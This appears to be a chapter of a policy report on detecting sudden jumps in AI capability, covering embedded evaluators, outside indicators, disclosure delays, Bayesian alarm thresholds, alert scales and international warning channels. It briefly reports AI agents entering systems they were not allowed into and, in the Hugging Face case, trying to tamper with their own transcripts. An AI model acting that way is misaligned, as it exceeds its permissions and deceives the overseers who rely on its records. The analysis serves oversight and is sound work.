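An embedded auditor is an independent examiner who works inside a company with continuing access to its systems and records. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on company procedures that testing the model can't reveal, such as whether monitoring covers every internal use of it. Apollo earns money from this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument about timing still holds.

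On 12 September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, each pledged to admit embedded evaluators with access comparable to an employee's. On 29 September both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes independent external auditors. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the pledges but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

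Anthropic moved first, hosting METR for 11 weeks and naming the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. By that standard, Accenture is a poor choice, regardless of the quality of its work.

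OpenAI took until 16 November, 65 days after the pledge, to sign agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls them credible partners but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention the September pledge. Mowshowitz hopes this first phase will lead to something closer to the original promise.

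Auditors also need staff who will talk to them, because an auditor with full access to documents can still miss what nobody wrote down. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties.

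For governments, the largest gap in these arrangements is that nothing in the pledges clearly obliges anyone to tell them if an embedded evaluator finds that research has suddenly sped up. Officials may learn of it only when the evaluator publishes, after the company has removed what it considers confidential. Anthropic acknowledges that the standards for access, reporting and funding are not settled.

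Nuclear power offers a stricter model. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant, and Kwon and Casper note that they have real-time access to monitoring data. The inspectors are federal employees, so they report directly to the regulator and the plant's owner can't replace them with friendlier ones. The industry still pays most of the cost through fees that the commission sets. Chan and colleagues also cite the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which charges the national banks it supervises. These examples suggest that auditors can be paid with industry money without being compromised, if the company can't decide who gets the money or withhold it. Illinois has taken a small step in this direction by charging large developers for the cost of administering its law.

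A nuclear inspector can check a reading against the conditions of the plant's licence. An inspector at an AI company would have no such standard, because nobody has licensed a frontier model or set a safe rate of improvement. The inspector could report that the pace of improvement had doubled, but officials would have to decide for themselves how serious that was. The inspector would also need to understand research that changes every few months, and the people who can are those the companies most want to hire.

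From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor may see unredacted documents, though the developer can require it to read them on the premises and take no copies. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted report and send a redacted copy to the state. The audits are useful for checking whether a developer follows its own rules, but they are far too slow to warn of a sudden change in capability. If something happened just after one audit, more than a year could pass before it appeared in the next report. The auditor's task is also to judge compliance with the law, not to measure how capable the models have become.

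### Watching from outside

Outside observation is the only route that needs no cooperation, and it may be most useful for helping regulators decide which companies to question. A large data centre is hard to hide, because it needs planning permission, a grid connection and cooling equipment that is visible from above. Its power supply limits the computing it can do. Suppose each AI chip, with its share of cooling and networking, draws 1.5 kilowatts and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A 100-megawatt data centre could run about 67,000 chips and reach the state laws' threshold of 10^26 operations in about six weeks. Officials could use such estimates to list every company able to train a frontier model, and then ask each what it has trained.

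Chip purchases serve the same purpose and can give earlier notice, since companies order chips before they switch them on. But many developers rent chips from cloud companies, so sales records may show the cloud company instead of the developer using the chips.

A data center's power use and chips don't show what its computing is for. The same building might serve customers one month and run thousands of AI systems doing research the next. Better algorithms could also speed up research without new chips or extra power. Outside observation is therefore weakest at detecting the kind of transition that most worries Chan and colleagues.

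Hiring and prices provide a little more information about what happens inside AI companies. Toner and colleagues suggest that a company that lays off junior research engineers while recruiting research scientists may expect to automate engineering soon. They warn that this signal would lag if AI took over the work quickly, because a company can sideline staff long before it dismisses them. A falling price for a fixed level of ability suggests that models are becoming more efficient to run, though cheaper chips or fiercer competition can also lower prices. Prices can't be used to track models that a company keeps for itself, because it doesn't sell them.

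*Measuring AI R&D Automation* names the distribution of compute and the number of researchers as the best places for outsiders to start. Such estimates are more useful in combination. For example, if a company's data centres keep growing while its releases slow down and its prices stay high, it may be reserving its best models for research. A failed training run could produce the same pattern, so the pattern justifies little more than asking the company about it.

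A government may be able to observe companies abroad only from the outside. Toner and colleagues suggest that the United States and its allies consider using their intelligence services to learn about research automation in foreign companies beyond their jurisdiction. Secret intelligence can reveal things that satellites can't, but a government may be unable to show anyone else the evidence.

### How long the news took in 2026

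The events of 2026 give some idea of how long information took to leave a company through these channels. Most involved AI agents getting into systems they should not have entered, rather than a sudden change in capability.

| Event | When it happened | When others learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | 10 September, when the Australian government was told | 84 days |
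| Anthropic's models breach outside organisations | From April | 30 July, when Anthropic disclosed it | 91 to 120 days for the earliest |
| Google case | May | September, when confirmation came | 93 to 152 days |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed it | 3 to 5 days |

The ranges reflect cases where only the month is certain. Apart from the Australian case, the dates are those of public statements, so some officials may have heard earlier in private. Even so, delays of about three months were normal when the news had to come from the developer. In 84 days, time horizons grow to 1.6 times their original length if they double every four months, and to 2.6 times if they double every two months.

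The only quick disclosure came from the victim, Hugging Face, which announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI didn't work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July. Under every deadline in the state laws, a developer can be slow to notice an incident and still report it on time. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the 72 hours in Illinois begin when the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. If that law had applied and OpenAI had formed that belief on 20 July, a report on 23 July would have been on time, a week after the public found out. A company that took 81 days to notice a breach and three more to report it would also meet the deadline. A shorter deadline can't fix this, but requiring developers to keep logs of what their internal agents do, and to check them within a set time, might.

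The definitions would have excluded most of these cases anyway. None is known to have killed or injured anyone or caused damage on the scale of a catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack is the most likely to qualify as a critical safety incident, because the agents tried to tamper with their own transcripts, which could count as deceiving the developer. Even then, someone would have to show that it materially increased catastrophic risk.

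A capability transition could take longer to become public, since there is no victim to complain. But developers test their models for dangerous abilities and may notice a jump sooner than they would notice a stray agent. The only 2026 case directly about capability supports this more hopeful view. OpenAI's safety framework sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September it declared Astra its first model at that level, and on 3 September it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations, with the strongest cyber abilities restricted.

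Governments had 27 days to prepare if they acted on the first statement, but only two if they waited for the formal rating. Twenty-seven days is enough to warn the operators of power grids and hospitals, but not enough for them to replace old software. Governments should therefore begin preparing when a developer can no longer rule out a dangerous level, rather than wait for it to confirm one.

OpenAI made that early statement voluntarily. California's law required it to publish a summary of its risk assessment by the day of release, 3 September, and to include any assessment of risks from internal use in its next confidential summary. If those summaries were due at the end of each calendar quarter, a company could have waited until 30 September to tell the state, almost four weeks after customers began using the model.

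## From a signal to a risk assessment

A government that receives the figures in time still has to interpret them, estimate the risk, and decide how to respond, usually before anyone knows for certain what happened.

### Four questions

An alarm can be correct and still matter little. If a model suddenly gets much better at chess, its capability has changed but nobody is in more danger. An assessor therefore has to answer four questions separately:

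1. Has the model's capability really changed?
2. Could the new capability cause serious harm?
3. Who can use the model, and with what tools?
4. Will the safeguards hold?

Test scores can show that capability has changed, but judging the harm requires people who know how attackers or weapons programmes work. Account records show who has access, and staged attacks show how well the safeguards hold up. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google makes a similar separation, first assessing what a model could do without protections and then the risk that remains with them in place. In the second assessment, Google considers how widely it will release the model, how often people have tried to misuse similar ones, and whether a rival's less protected model already offers the same capability.

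The assessor multiplies the answers together. Suppose there is a 25% chance that capability has changed, a 20% chance that such a change is dangerous, a 30% chance that somebody who would misuse it has access, and a 10% chance that the safeguards fail. The overall chance of harm is 0.15%. Each figure has to assume that the earlier answers were yes, which matters most for the safeguards. A model that has suddenly become better at hacking is also better at breaking out of the system that contains it. If that raises the chance of failure from 10% to 50%, the overall risk rises fivefold, and an assessor who reuses last quarter's rating of the safeguards will miss the increase.

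After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI concluded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments, can't be the only protection for highly capable models. The company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before it reaches customers. It relies mainly on containment and monitoring during research, and more on the model's own good behaviour as access widens. The same test results can therefore justify running a model in a sandbox but not releasing it.

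### How much an alarm should change the estimate

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is real. Suppose the chance of a capability transition in any one quarter is 2%. A detector catches 80% of real transitions and goes off by mistake in 5% of the other quarters. In 1,000 quarters there will be 20 transitions, of which the detector catches 16, and 980 ordinary quarters, in which it gives 49 false alarms. So 16 of the 65 alarms are real:

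P(transition given an alarm) = (0.02 × 0.80) / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.25

Using odds makes it easier to add further evidence. The odds of a transition start at 1 to 49. An alarm is 16 times as likely when there is a transition as when there isn't (80% divided by 5%), so after one alarm the odds are 16 to 49. A second alarm from an equally good and fully independent detector multiplies the odds by 16 again, making them 256 to 49.

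| What the detectors show | Probability of a transition |
|---|---|
| One detector, no alarm | 0.4% |
| One alarm, and an independent detector stays silent | 6% |
| One alarm | 25% |
| Two alarms from detectors with overlapping data | 37% |
| Two alarms from independent detectors | 84% |

A second alarm is weaker evidence when the two detectors use overlapping data, because an error that sets off one will often set off the other. If two indices share several benchmarks and a new model was trained on the answers to those benchmarks, both indices will jump. The 37% in the table is based on the assumption that the second detector goes off 90% of the time when the first alarm is real and 50% of the time when it is false, so a second alarm multiplies the odds that the first is real by only 1.8. The competing readings of Claude Mythos Preview's scores also relied on overlapping data. Staff time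 records or research spending would be a better check on a jump in benchmark scores, because a leaked test can't affect them.

The result also depends heavily on the detector's error rate and the starting probability. With the 38% error rate that Ho and colleagues found for their detector, an alarm would raise a 2% probability only to about 4%, even if the detector caught 80% of real transitions. With the better detector and a starting probability of 10%, a single alarm would raise the probability to 64%. Assessors should write down their starting probability before any alarm, because afterwards it is tempting to choose one that supports the decision they prefer.

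### When to act

Let *p* be the probability of a transition, *F* the cost of acting on a false alarm, and *M* the cost of a miss, meaning the extra loss from failing to act on a real one. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *pM*, and acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. Acting is better when *pM* is larger than (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold for responding is a probability of 1/21, or about 5%. The starting probability of 2% is below it, and the 25% that follows a single alarm is well above it. Officials should therefore respond to a single alarm, even though three out of four will be false. They would be wise to explain this in public beforehand, because a monitor that works as intended will look wrong most times it raises an alarm.

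Harm, access and safeguards affect the decision by changing the loss from a miss. If strong containment reduces that loss from 20 to 4, the threshold rises from 5% to 20%.

Each possible response also has its own threshold. Suppose tightening access to a model causes losses of 1 and would prevent losses of 20, holding back a release for a few weeks causes losses of 10 and would prevent 40, and stopping all work on the most capable models causes losses of 60 and would prevent 60. The thresholds are then 5%, 20% and 50%. It makes sense to take the less disruptive steps early, while the evidence is still weak, and keep the more disruptive ones for stronger evidence. Reversible steps have an advantage because the losses from a false alarm depend on how long the response lasts. If checks disprove an alarm after two weeks, a pause that can end then causes about a thirteenth of the losses of one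 fixed at six months.

A few measures are worth taking without an alarm. Fist and colleagues look for policies that cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks from automated research never materialise. If a measure is worthwhile anyway, *F* is zero or negative and no threshold has to be met before acting. They also suggest that when automation passes a dangerous level, governments should give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work and to spreading the benefits of existing AI. A false alarm would then waste less than one that led to a complete halt, because the staff and computers would still be doing useful work.

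Companies already use some responses of this kind. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that pages the safety, security and research teams when a model has probably broken through an important security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The threshold for pausing is therefore close to zero, which is sensible when the response is to interrupt one job. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers.

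Last summer OpenAI also took a larger but reversible step. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, on the latest models it meant to release. In November Anthropic took another reversible step, putting off training its next model by at least six weeks. According to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), the company said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would wait longer if safety or security progress was unsatisfactory by January.

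### An alert scale

An alert scale settles these decisions in advance. The one below is illustrative and uses the thresholds just calculated.

| Level | Probability | Typical evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Under 5% | No alarm, or a fault in the test explains the alarm | Test on schedule, save checkpoints, rehearse the higher levels |
| Watch | 5 to 20% | One alarm that an independent indicator fails to confirm | Repeat the tests within days, tighten access, tell the government in confidence |
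| Warning | 20 to 50% | One good alarm, or several that share data | Hold back wider release and the largest training run for some weeks, brief the operators of critical services |
| Emergency | Over 50% | Independent alarms that agree | Stop training and using the models concerned, start the government measures prepared in advance |

The scale assumes that the capability could do serious harm and that the safeguards are no better than usual. A jump in chess ability, for example, would stay at Normal whatever its probability. If the developer has published the model's parameters, most of the responses in the table come too late, so an alarm before publication should count for more.

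The scale also needs rules for lowering a model's level. A model that an alarm has put at Warning could stay there until the result from an independent indicator is available. If that indicator doesn't raise an alarm, the probability falls to 6% and the level to Watch. Without such a rule, officials who fear blame for lowering the level too soon may never lower it, and companies will stop taking the level seriously.

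### The thresholds companies use

The three leading developers have written capability thresholds into their safety frameworks, with no probabilities attached.

| Company | What the thresholds cover | When AI research becomes a concern |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known types of chemical and biological weapon; new types; sabotage by AI systems with sensitive access; automated research | AI could replace all the company's research staff at competitive cost, or the pace of progress doubles, plausibly because of AI, and seems likely to rise further |
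| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | AI could add to existing routes to severe harm (High) or open new ones (Critical) |
| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI research and loss of control | AI has made progress "substantially" faster than in the past, or could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |

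The wording in the table comes from Google's framework, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and The Decoder's report on that framework. These thresholds mainly address whether a capability is dangerous, and do not specify how sure the company must be that a model has reached one. "Substantially faster" could mean 1.3 times or 3 times, and METR's estimate for Anthropic in October covered that whole range.

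Google's framework comes closest to a graded scale. It has "tracked" levels for lesser dangers below its critical ones, and alert thresholds set to trigger before a model could reach a critical level unnoticed between full assessments. Google says it may test more often or adjust these thresholds if fast progress uses up its safety margin. But it may decide on safeguards only when a model reaches a critical level, so an alert can lead to a discussion about what to do rather than a prepared response. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the tracked levels but finds that the framework relies on Google's own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

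The EU's code of practice has developers set their own thresholds and tells them how to do it. A developer that signs it defines tiers for each systemic risk (a large-scale risk from the most capable models), including at least one tier that its models haven't reached. It also has to leave a safety margin and estimate when its models will pass the next tier. The estimate helps a monitor because a model that passes the tier a year early is evidence of a transition.

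Risk managers in other industries use key risk indicators, measurements that rise as danger grows. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) pairs each such indicator with a measurement of how well a safeguard works. For example, a model that reaches a given score on a hacking test would need safeguards that block a given share of attacks. An auditor can then check both numbers. Choosing numbers that keep the risk below the agreed limit is difficult and requires an estimate of harm.

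### Thresholds that move

A threshold is only useful if it stays in place as models approach it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before models reached the next level. Anthropic dropped that commitment in a complete rewrite of the policy on 24 February 2026. It explained that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

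The action formula supports part of this argument. Suppose a pause costs 10 and would prevent losses of 40 if every developer joined. The threshold for acting is then 20%. If rivals carry on, the same pause might prevent losses of only 10, which raises the threshold to 50%. A company acting alone therefore has reason to wait for stronger evidence than a group acting together would need.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations involving models that cross the research threshold. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when it has strong evidence that all competitors near that level can make a strong case that their models are safe, in which case Anthropic will match them. The policy makes no firm promise for the most likely situation, in which a few rivals are close behind and nobody is sure how good their safeguards are. Anthropic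 says it would strongly consider pausing in that case, and its delay in November shows that it sometimes will.

Anthropic has also changed its research threshold, which it added in October 2024, split in two in March 2025 and revised in April and July 2026. The July revision makes clear that a steady pace of progress doesn't cross the threshold, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. This follows from the aim of detecting self-reinforcing acceleration, and Anthropic admits that the threshold has been difficult to define in practice. But the revision took effect on 8 July, a week before the date on which, in METR's later view, the company's models had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold.

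That timing doesn't prove that Anthropic moved the threshold to avoid crossing it. Companies learn as they test, and some old thresholds were poor. In 2024, for example, Anthropic decided that the level of autonomy it had chosen to trigger stronger safeguards didn't require them, and made it a signal for further tests instead. But an outsider can't easily tell a correction from an excuse. To help with this, a company could apply both the old and new definitions for at least two risk reports, as a careful evaluator does when replacing a test. If a model crossed only the old threshold, the company would have to explain why that no longer matters.

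Other companies have also changed their limits. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI dropped a rule against releasing any model above "medium" risk, and said it would consider releasing even a "critical"-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that eight companies' policies include conditions for halting development and twelve include rules for changing the policy.

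Shared thresholds would be harder for one company to move. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed common safety standards for the industry. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before a model passed each agreed level of capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the main measure would be perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity is another way of expressing a model's loss:

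perplexity = exp(average loss per token)

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

Perplexity has the same weakness as the loss as a basis for thresholds, because it can fall smoothly while a particular ability jumps. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that OpenAI's published perplexity figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Perplexity could be useful for comparing one company's models on a fixed text, but it is a weak basis for limits that rivals have to trust.

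On the same day, Dario Amodei proposed a rule that needs no capability threshold. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* describes it as a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help build a more capable successor. METR's standard evaluation takes one to two weeks, so there would be time to test the model and act on the results. The drawback is that companies would have to wait with every new frontier model, including the great majority that bring no transition. Somebody would also have to check that staff weren't using the model for research in the meantime.

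### When nobody can rule it out

OpenAI issued its first cyber warning about Astra in August because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. A precautionary rating like this fits the action formula, which says that if a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, a company should start responding at a probability of about 5%, long before it can confirm anything. OpenAI applied its strictest security rules to work with Astra, monitored every use of the model that involved tools, and kept many jobs paused until they met the new standard.

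The phrase "cannot rule out" is weak because it covers anything from a small doubt to near certainty. Developers may use it because a model did alarmingly well, or because the tests were too easy to show anything. As models become too capable for their tests, developers will be able to rule out less and less, and officials will learn nothing from a rating that applies to every new model. Google uses the phrase to define one of its tracked levels, which a model reaches when its awareness of its situation and its ability to evade oversight mean that Google can't rule out the model seriously undermining human control.

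A rating would be much more informative if it included a rough probability and the main reason for doubt. For example, "about 10%, because the model completed every task we had" would need to be followed by harder tests, while "about 60%, because it took over a realistic company network" would require immediate action. Companies may resist giving numbers that lawyers could later quote, but they could share them with a regulator in confidence.

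A precautionary rating also needs a planned response. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, noted that the company had not yet worked out what it would do about Critical capabilities. When the Astra warning came 16 months later, OpenAI tightened its safeguards within days but was still promising to revise the framework. In September, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The paper describes full safety cases, the detailed arguments that other high-risk industries use, as a goal the company is still working towards.

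### Putting a number on harm

The formula needs a measure of the harm a miss would cause, but there is no agreed way to calculate one, and the definitions of harm in use differ enormously. Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19, which killed millions of people. The company's leaked draft of a federal bill would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates said the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic agreed to revise it.

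The assumed cost of missing a real danger can affect the decision to pause a model more than anything the detectors measure. Suppose that a pause costs $200 million if the alarm is false. If a miss would cost $1 billion, pausing is worthwhile when the probability that the alarm is real exceeds 17%. If a miss would cost $1 trillion, that threshold falls to 0.02%, a difference too large for better benchmarks to resolve.

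Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis, and the EU code lets developers express risk in numbers or in words. Words are easier to agree on but can hide large differences, since two assessors who both write "high" may have in mind figures that differ by a factor of a hundred. A more honest practice would be to give low, central and high estimates of the harm and check whether all three lead to the same decision. Officials would then need to ask their experts to narrow the estimate only if the decision changed.

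### When experts disagree

Experts disagree about how likely a transition is and how bad it would be to miss one. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, write from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI is likely to cause human extinction if development continues as it is. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 0.01%. In the worked example, the probability of a transition is still 0.4% after a quarter without an alarm, so somebody with this view would want to act whatever the monitor showed. Barnett and Scher accordingly want governments to start now on building the means to halt frontier AI. Somebody who thinks a miss would be only twice as bad as a false alarm has a threshold of 33%, and wouldn't act on a single alarm. Better detectors won't settle this disagreement, because the two sides differ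 mainly on how bad a miss would be compared with a false alarm.

Disagreement about likelihood is easier to handle. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked about AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance of such AI existing before 2100 and, assuming it does, a median date of 2050. The median answer from superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, was 2047. In July 2026, the forecast date for the first general AI system on the public forecasting site Metaculus was October 2032. The questions use different definitions, which may explain part of the 18-year gap between the experts and Metaculus.

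These dates imply very different starting probabilities. Suppose, very roughly, that the arrival of general AI counts as a capability transition and is equally likely in every quarter. The Metaculus date then implies about 2.7% a quarter and the experts' forecast about 0.5%. With the detectors from the worked example, the estimates would change as follows:

| Starting view | Before any alarm | After one alarm | After two independent alarms |
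|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 2.7% | 31% | 88% |
| Expert panel | 0.5% | 8% | 58% |

After one alarm, one group would be at Warning on the alert scale and the other at Watch. After a second independent alarm, both would be at Emergency. A government whose advisers disagree about timelines can therefore still agree on a plan in advance, if the advisers accept the same detectors and the same costs. A second independent indicator brings the advisers closer to agreement than further debate about the date does.

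## How warnings pass between countries today

Most of the leading AI companies are American, but customers and attackers around the world use their models. If one of these models suddenly became much better at breaking into computer networks, hospitals in Nairobi and Seoul would need the warning as much as hospitals in Chicago. No treaty requires the United States to share that warning abroad. News of AI risk crosses borders through a few panels, networks and reporting schemes. Governments set up most of these for other purposes. In September 2026, the United States and China also promised each other a channel for urgent alerts.

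### A yearly report on the science

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contribute. Governments and international organisations nominate the members of an advisory panel that comments on the drafts. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also comment. The writers have full control of the content and make no policy recommendations.

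The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Two short updates came out in autumn 2025, one on new capabilities and one on safeguards. The report draws together existing research, so its evidence is mostly public. Company reviewers may know more, but they don't have to share it.

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI begins to speed up AI research. That is a fair summary of expert opinion, but the range is so wide that almost any measurement would fit it. A monitor needs a narrower forecast to tell when a measurement is unexpected enough to justify an alarm.

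The edition describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, because AI gains abilities quickly while evidence of the risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw writes in a foreword that risk management frameworks are still immature and have few quantitative benchmarks. The previous section's rule for acting offers a partial way out, because it needs only rough estimates of the probability and costs.

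The edition reported that AI agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the report, had an 80% time horizon of 70 minutes on METR's tasks. The two sets of tasks may differ, but if "reliably" means about 80% of the time, the edition's figure was already less than half the current one when it was published.

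### The UN panel and its Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created a second body in August 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve as individuals and do not represent their governments. The Assembly asked them to summarize the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects each year without prescribing policy. It excluded military uses from their work. The panel can also write shorter briefs on particular topics, and its co-chairs can update the Assembly up to twice a year.

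The panel presents its yearly summary to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments, companies and other groups. The Assembly scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 over the objections of the United States. This opposition weakens the panel's position in the country whose companies have most of the relevant data.

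Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 International AI Safety Report to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN's broader work. A capability transition therefore fits better in that report, though the UN panel has a wider membership.

Neither panel can demand data or test a model on its own authority. Suppose a member hears from a friend at an AI company that research there has become three times as fast. The member can't put a private conversation into a report that rests on evidence other scientists can check. The member could tell a government informally, but neither panel's mandate sets out a procedure for that.

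### Institutes that test together

Some companies let government AI security institutes test models before release, which gives the institutes more information about those models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to link their institutes in a network. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya, but not China.

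The network ran three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. In the first, institutes tested the same open model, Meta's Llama 3.1, and compared their results. The second examined safeguards in ten languages, and the third tested agents for data leaks, fraud and cyber skills. The exercises mainly helped the institutes make their methods comparable, which is useful preparation for a real alarm because changing the test harness alone can move a score by 37 percentage points. If the Japanese institute reported a jump in capability, the British one would have a better idea of whether its own tests measured the same thing.

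The exercises were not a system for passing on urgent results. A company that lets one institute test an unreleased model does not automatically agree to let the others see the scores. The British and American institutes have come closest to real sharing. In late 2024 they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. With the company's consent, the same approach could let a second institute repeat a test within days of a surprising result. The repeat would catch mistakes in how the test was run, but would not reveal whether the answers had leaked.

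### A questionnaire and a regulator

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a reporting framework for AI developers. It grew out of the Hiroshima process, in which the G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct in 2023. Since February 2025, companies have been able to answer standard questions about how they identify risks, protect their systems and handle incidents. The OECD publishes the answers and expects companies to update them every year.

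The framework's questions are mostly about procedures, so a company whose research had doubled in pace since last year might still be able to give the same answers truthfully. The framework lets governments compare companies' promises, but it would be a poor way to learn of a capability transition.

The EU AI Office has much stronger powers. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of finding that a model meets, or will meet, the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations of training compute. Since August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test models itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. A panel of independent scientists can also send the office a formal alert if the scientists suspect that a model poses a specific risk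 across the EU.

A warning that reaches the AI Office can therefore lead to action covering 27 countries. The office can also pass confidential information to regulators outside the EU, but only where an agreement guarantees that they will protect it. Its main weakness, as described earlier, is that it learns little about models that companies use only internally. The compute notice does not fill that gap, because it covers how much computing went into a model but not what the model can do.

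### A year against a few months

| Body or channel | What it receives | How often it reports | Unpublished data | What it could do with the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Research and reviewers' comments | Yearly, with some updates | Little | Explain it to governments |
| UN scientific panel | Research | Yearly, with some briefings | Little | Raise it at the UN |
| Network of institutes | Members' methods and some test results | No fixed schedule for alerts | Yes, but held by individual members | Repeat the tests |
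| OECD framework | Companies' answers about their procedures | Yearly | No | Publish the answers |
| EU AI Office | Notices, documents and incident reports | As events happen | Yes, mostly on models sold in the EU | Investigate, test, restrict or withdraw |
| US–China channel | Alerts about serious incidents | As events happen, once it operates | Not announced | Not announced |

Suppose a yearly report stops taking in new evidence two months before publication. Readers learn of a change two months later if it happens just before the cut-off, but 14 months later if it happens just after. The average delay is eight months. If time horizons double every four months, they grow fourfold in eight months and about elevenfold in 14.

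A feedback loop in AI research would make the delay more serious. In Chan and colleagues' central calculation, the pace of progress nearly quadruples in the first 14 months of full automation and reaches ten times its starting value about three months later. If a report came at an unlucky time, its readers would first learn of the acceleration when most of the time to respond had gone.

Claude Mythos Preview, the attack on Hugging Face, GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating and METR's estimate for Anthropic all came in 2026, after the February edition of the International AI Safety Report. A government that relied only on full editions would have to wait until about February 2027 to read about any of them.

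### What the panels are good for

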